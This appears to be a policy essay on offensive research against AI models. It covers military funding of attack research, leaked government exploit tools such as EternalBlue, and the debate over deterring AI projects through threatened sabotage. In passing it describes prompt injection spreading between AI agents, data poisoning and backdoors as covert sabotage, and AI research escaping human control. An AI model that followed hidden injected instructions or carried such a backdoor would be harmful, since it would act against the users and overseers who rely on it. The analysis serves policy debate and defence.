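Research on attacking AI makes it safer when someone uses the results to fix the systems people depend on, and more dangerous when the results are kept secret, the weaknesses go unfixed and the secret then leaks. Researchers have fixed some AI models in the laboratory, but there is little evidence about leaks of AI attack tools. Much of the argument therefore rests on comparisons with ordinary software and nuclear weapons.

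### Attacks as a test of defences

The best argument for attack research is that nobody can trust a defence until capable people have tried to break it. Without the adaptive attacks described earlier, companies might have relied on weak language-model defences until a criminal or a foreign army broke them.

Finding a weakness helps only if someone then repairs it. In RAND's simulation, reflectors made a radar detector less accurate, and retraining restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched at least 11 software flaws that nobody had planted for the contest. But models trained to resist one kind of attack often fail against another, and SABER does not fund repairs to the vehicles it attacks.

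The argument also applies only to attacks that defenders hear about. A red team can help the military by telling an American drone's developers how it beat the drone, but a carmaker that uses a similar model gains nothing if the method stays secret. The argument therefore strongly supports publishing attacks and testing one's own systems, but only weakly supports collecting secret attacks.

### Military money and university research

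Academics publish many of the new attacks on AI, and the US military pays for some of their work. Critics object that this money draws universities into preparing for war. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) bases this argument on the Pentagon's calls for proposals.

The researchers started with 46,175 funding calls from the federal grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and obtained 7,187 PDF documents dated from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the text, group calls that the department had reissued under nearly identical titles, and sort passages into 40 topics. They did this to choose documents for close reading, not to measure how common anything was. They concentrated on three long-running basic research programmes and a selection from 101 DARPA search results for "AI".

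The Pentagon defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind. A 2024 fellowship call quoted that definition, then required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing suggested that the results could help artillery find targets. Widder and colleagues argue that the "basic" label lets academics avoid moral questions about military use, while applicants learn to frame problems as the military does. Academics also influence the military, since their new methods soon appeared in its calls.

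Widder and colleagues also found that funding calls often praise a technique and then name a flaw that needs more research. A 2020 call on adversarial machine learning cited the success of self-driving cars but said tiny changes could easily defeat deep learning. Calls in 2017 and 2018 had referred to deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several had barred it altogether. Widder and colleagues see this as a way to justify further investment. But the flaw was real, and a funder trying to fix it would have written much the same thing.

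Supporters of military funding can point out that universities usually publish the results of basic research. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, by default accepts only money that leaves it free to publish. Anyone can then use the results to protect civilian systems, as they can with GARD's free tools. The funding does not always silence critics either. Gururaja, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged receiving some military money, though not for that work. Still, a university that depends so heavily on one funder may find it hard to turn down a project.

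The calls show what the Pentagon hoped to fund, but not which teams won money or what they did with it. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative and say that a study of the contracts could deepen it. They also did not compare these calls with those of civilian agencies, which have their own priorities. They give good evidence that "basic" research can have an openly military purpose, but they do not show that the money changed what academics study.

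### Would rivals do the research anyway?

Supporters of attack research argue, probably correctly, that rivals will study attacks on AI whatever the US does. A Russian-speaking espionage group has already stolen and studied a drone's vision software, and anyone can read the published attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's AI data centres, because that is their job.

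This is a good reason to find out which attacks are possible, but American research can still add to the danger. A rival who steals a tool that contractors spent two years perfecting may save two years of work. Developing an attack also does not protect against similar ones unless somebody uses it to develop a defence. An American method for poisoning a rival's training data, for example, does not by itself make American training data any safer.

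### What happened when EternalBlue leaked

EternalBlue, the leaked NSA tool behind the WannaCry attack, is the best-documented case of a government's attack tool causing harm. WannaCry, which demanded a ransom from its victims, began on 12 May 2017. It hit 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to Johnson's *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (2017). KnowBe4 estimated the damage in the first four days at more than $1 billion, but it sells security services and so has an interest in a high figure. The US government later blamed North Korea and put the number of computers at more than 300,000, according to WVTF's *U.S. Says North Korea 'Directly Responsible' For WannaCry Ransomware Attack* (2017).

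A second attack, NotPetya, followed in June and also used EternalBlue, as eWeek reported. The White House blamed Russia and said the attack had caused billions of dollars in damage across three continents (Insurance Journal (2018)). The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, the main target, which leaves about a fifth in other countries. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so EternalBlue cannot account for all of the harm.

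Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the WannaCry attack showed why governments should not stockpile software flaws. US officials replied that the government disclosed most of the flaws it found (Fortune, 2017). President Trump's homeland security adviser said people should blame the hackers, not the NSA (Inquirer, *White House*, 2017). The hackers were responsible for the attack, but the NSA could have reduced the damage by reporting the flaw earlier.

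It is hard to estimate how much earlier disclosure would have reduced the harm from WannaCry. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, about two months before the attack, but many organisations still had not installed it when the attack began. Earlier disclosure would have given them years to update instead of weeks, though some would probably still have done nothing. EternalBlue is therefore strong evidence that secret tools can leak, but weaker evidence that disclosure would have prevented the harm.

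A more recent leak may have started with a contractor. In March 2026 Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones, as an example of how advanced attack tools spread (Daring Fireball, *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit*, 2026). Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) reports that two anonymous former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris said its hacking division had built at least part of the kit. An employee of that division seems to have sold it to the Russian government, though this account is partly speculation. If it is right, good network security would not have been enough to prevent the leak, because it came from an insider. SABER also relies on contractors to build its attack tools.

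Neither case shows how often such tools leak, because the public does not know how many have stayed secret.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Attack tools for AI are software, so a thief can copy them easily. Under SABER, DARPA plans to combine several contractors' techniques in one toolkit, so a single theft could expose many of them. The harm would depend on the kind of attack the stolen tools carry out.

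WannaCry spread between computers without human help. If infections doubled every hour, one infected computer would become 262,144 in 18 hours. A printed pattern that blinds a drone's camera cannot spread by itself, because somebody has to print each copy and put it in front of a camera. EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used, also worked on a very common operating system, whereas a pattern designed for one AI model may work on only some other models.

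A leaked AI attack could do harm for longer than EternalBlue did, because there may be no reliable patch. But it might add little to what attackers already know, since so many attacks on AI are public.

The closest equivalent to EternalBlue would probably be an attack on AI agents. An attacker could hide an instruction that tells an agent to perform a harmful action and then pass the instruction on to other agents. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can influence one another. Many companies build agents on the same few commercial models, so one method might work against a large number of agents.

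Because SABER leaves out language models and agents, a leak of its tools would probably cause less civilian damage than EternalBlue did, but it could help an enemy disable American drones and vehicles. No government tool for attacking AI models is publicly known to have leaked, so both predictions are inferences from how the attacks work.

### What a rival would see

A rival can't easily tell whether the US is testing its own defences or preparing an attack. SABER, for example, tests American machines, but US Cyber Command is among the intended users of its attack tools. A cautious Chinese official would probably plan for an attack and order similar research, which American officials would then cite as a reason to do more.

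Fear of America's lead in AI could make this worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that foreign governments may worry that the US will gain a decisive advantage from AI and use it to threaten their countries' survival. They may worry even if such an advantage turns out to be technically impossible.

Ending attack research would not remove a rival's suspicion, because the rival could not verify that secret work had stopped. Publishing defensive results would help a little, although a government can publish some results and hide others. Disclosing an attack that also works on the rival's systems would be more convincing, because the US would be giving up a possible weapon. The military would resist such disclosures for the same reason.

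### Deterring an opponent's use of AI

If the US could disable an opponent's AI, the opponent might be less willing to depend on it in a war. For example, an army that expects its drones to fail has less reason to build its plans around them.

An attack that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, and revealing it gives the opponent a chance to repair the weakness. The US could demonstrate its skill on an old system and keep its newer methods secret, but the opponent might then conclude that its newer systems were safe.

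*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. It proposes a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement for opponents. Its example responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Neither requires attacking AI, so the need for deterrence does not by itself justify counter-AI research.

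### The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, took deterrence much further by proposing that states threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to dominate through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

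Hendrycks and Khoja set out the reasoning in their defence of the proposal:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might develop weapons that could overcome even a nuclear-armed rival.
2. The likeliest route is AI that does AI research without people. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls.
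3. Other states could not trust a promise of restraint, so they would see such a project as a threat to their survival.
4. They could disrupt it, because frontier AI needs huge data centres and fragile supply chains, and most AI companies have weak security.
5. They would therefore threaten sabotage, starting with limited interference and moving towards physical attacks if the project continued.
6. A state that expected this would avoid making a bid for dominance, and its rivals would have more reason to negotiate limits and inspections.

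Most counter-AI work targets a system that an opponent already uses, whereas MAIM targets the project developing it. Attacking such projects is not a stated purpose of the ONR and DARPA programmes described earlier, but data poisoning and backdoors could still be used for covert sabotage.

### Could states detect a dangerous project in time?

The plan requires each side to know what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that monitoring would produce both false alarms and missed threats. The US might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a better algorithm that required no new data centre. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed far less computing power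 than comparable American models.

Even fairly accurate monitoring could cause many false alarms. Suppose one of 40 large AI projects is a bid for dominance. If monitors have a 90 percent chance of spotting it and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, they will flag about four harmless projects on average.

MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to threaten it. MIRI also thinks it would be too late to act once AI research is fully automated, and would prefer an earlier limit that is easier to monitor, such as one on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres.

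Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the step from automated research to superintelligence would probably take months or years, leaving time to respond. They add that a threat can deter without a precise limit. The US has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies.

This fairly answers the demand for precise limits, but it does not solve the detection problem. An attack that shuts down a country's power grid is obvious, but a research project can gradually become more automated without any step that outsiders can see.

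### Would sabotage lead to war?

The American position on cyberattacks also creates a problem for the proposal. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could risk nuclear retaliation. China might consider that risk worse than the chance of American dominance, and so never carry out its threat.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also describes the opposite danger. He and two colleagues at RAND had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side might attack because it misread the other's progress. Nuclear deterrence was more stable because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike before a rival finishes its project.

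Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their plan. They say that agreed steps of escalation, from minor interference to serious attacks, would give both sides chances to back down, and that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it aims to stop a project rather than punish an attack afterwards.

Their reply is strongest if governments are already preparing to sabotage one another's AI projects, because agreed steps would be safer than improvised ones. But if governments are not yet doing so, promoting the plan could encourage the preparations it is meant to control. Mazarr saw no sign that either the US or China expected to fall suddenly and decisively behind.

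### Hidden and dispersed computing

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could also put its data centres underground or spread training across many sites. An attacker would have trouble finding and disabling every site, and the owner could rebuild. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

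Sabotaged training may also be easy to restart, because developers save copies of a model as they go. If they save one every day and notice the sabotage after five days, they lose about five days of training plus the cleanup time. An undetected backdoor could do more damage. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that China might only need to claim that it had planted one, since the US might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes.

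Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that protecting them would slow a state down in the race. They think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, as long as it slows the project and makes risky methods less attractive. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the plan, adding that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that each could still see and disable the other's.

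Later research suggests that a state could perhaps hide a large AI project under the sea, but it would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examined undersea data centres for training runs that would need the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Maintaining one would be extremely hard, and the cost would make sense only if secrecy were the state's top priority. Satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably detect the project during construction or maintenance.

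Locating a data centre doesn't reveal whether it is training AI, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whether an inspector could tell from its electricity use. The inspector would own a tamper-evident meter, but the operator would control everything on the data centre's side of it. An operator with enough energy storage could remove the signal by keeping the metered power use completely steady. The operator must also permit the meter's installation, so the method is better suited to monitoring under an agreement than to spying.

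### The conflict with protecting American models

Under MAIM, rival governments must be able to see and disrupt each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough to let those governments in. This would be hard to achieve, because a flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also let in a skilled criminal, especially one who uses AI.

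According to Delaney, one policy that would suit supporters of MAIM is avoiding level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels. But in Section 1513, Congress requires stronger protection for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. Stronger protection could also make the threats more extreme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain.

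Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay American AI by at least six months. The estimate is the product of a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it then acts, and a 60 percent chance that the US backs down. These three figures are personal judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39 percent.

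Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives that rely more on protection. Mazarr suggests that the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and harden its own so that a surprise attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose more resilient AI infrastructure, along with ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Under either approach, people would still have to attack American systems to find out whether the protection worked.
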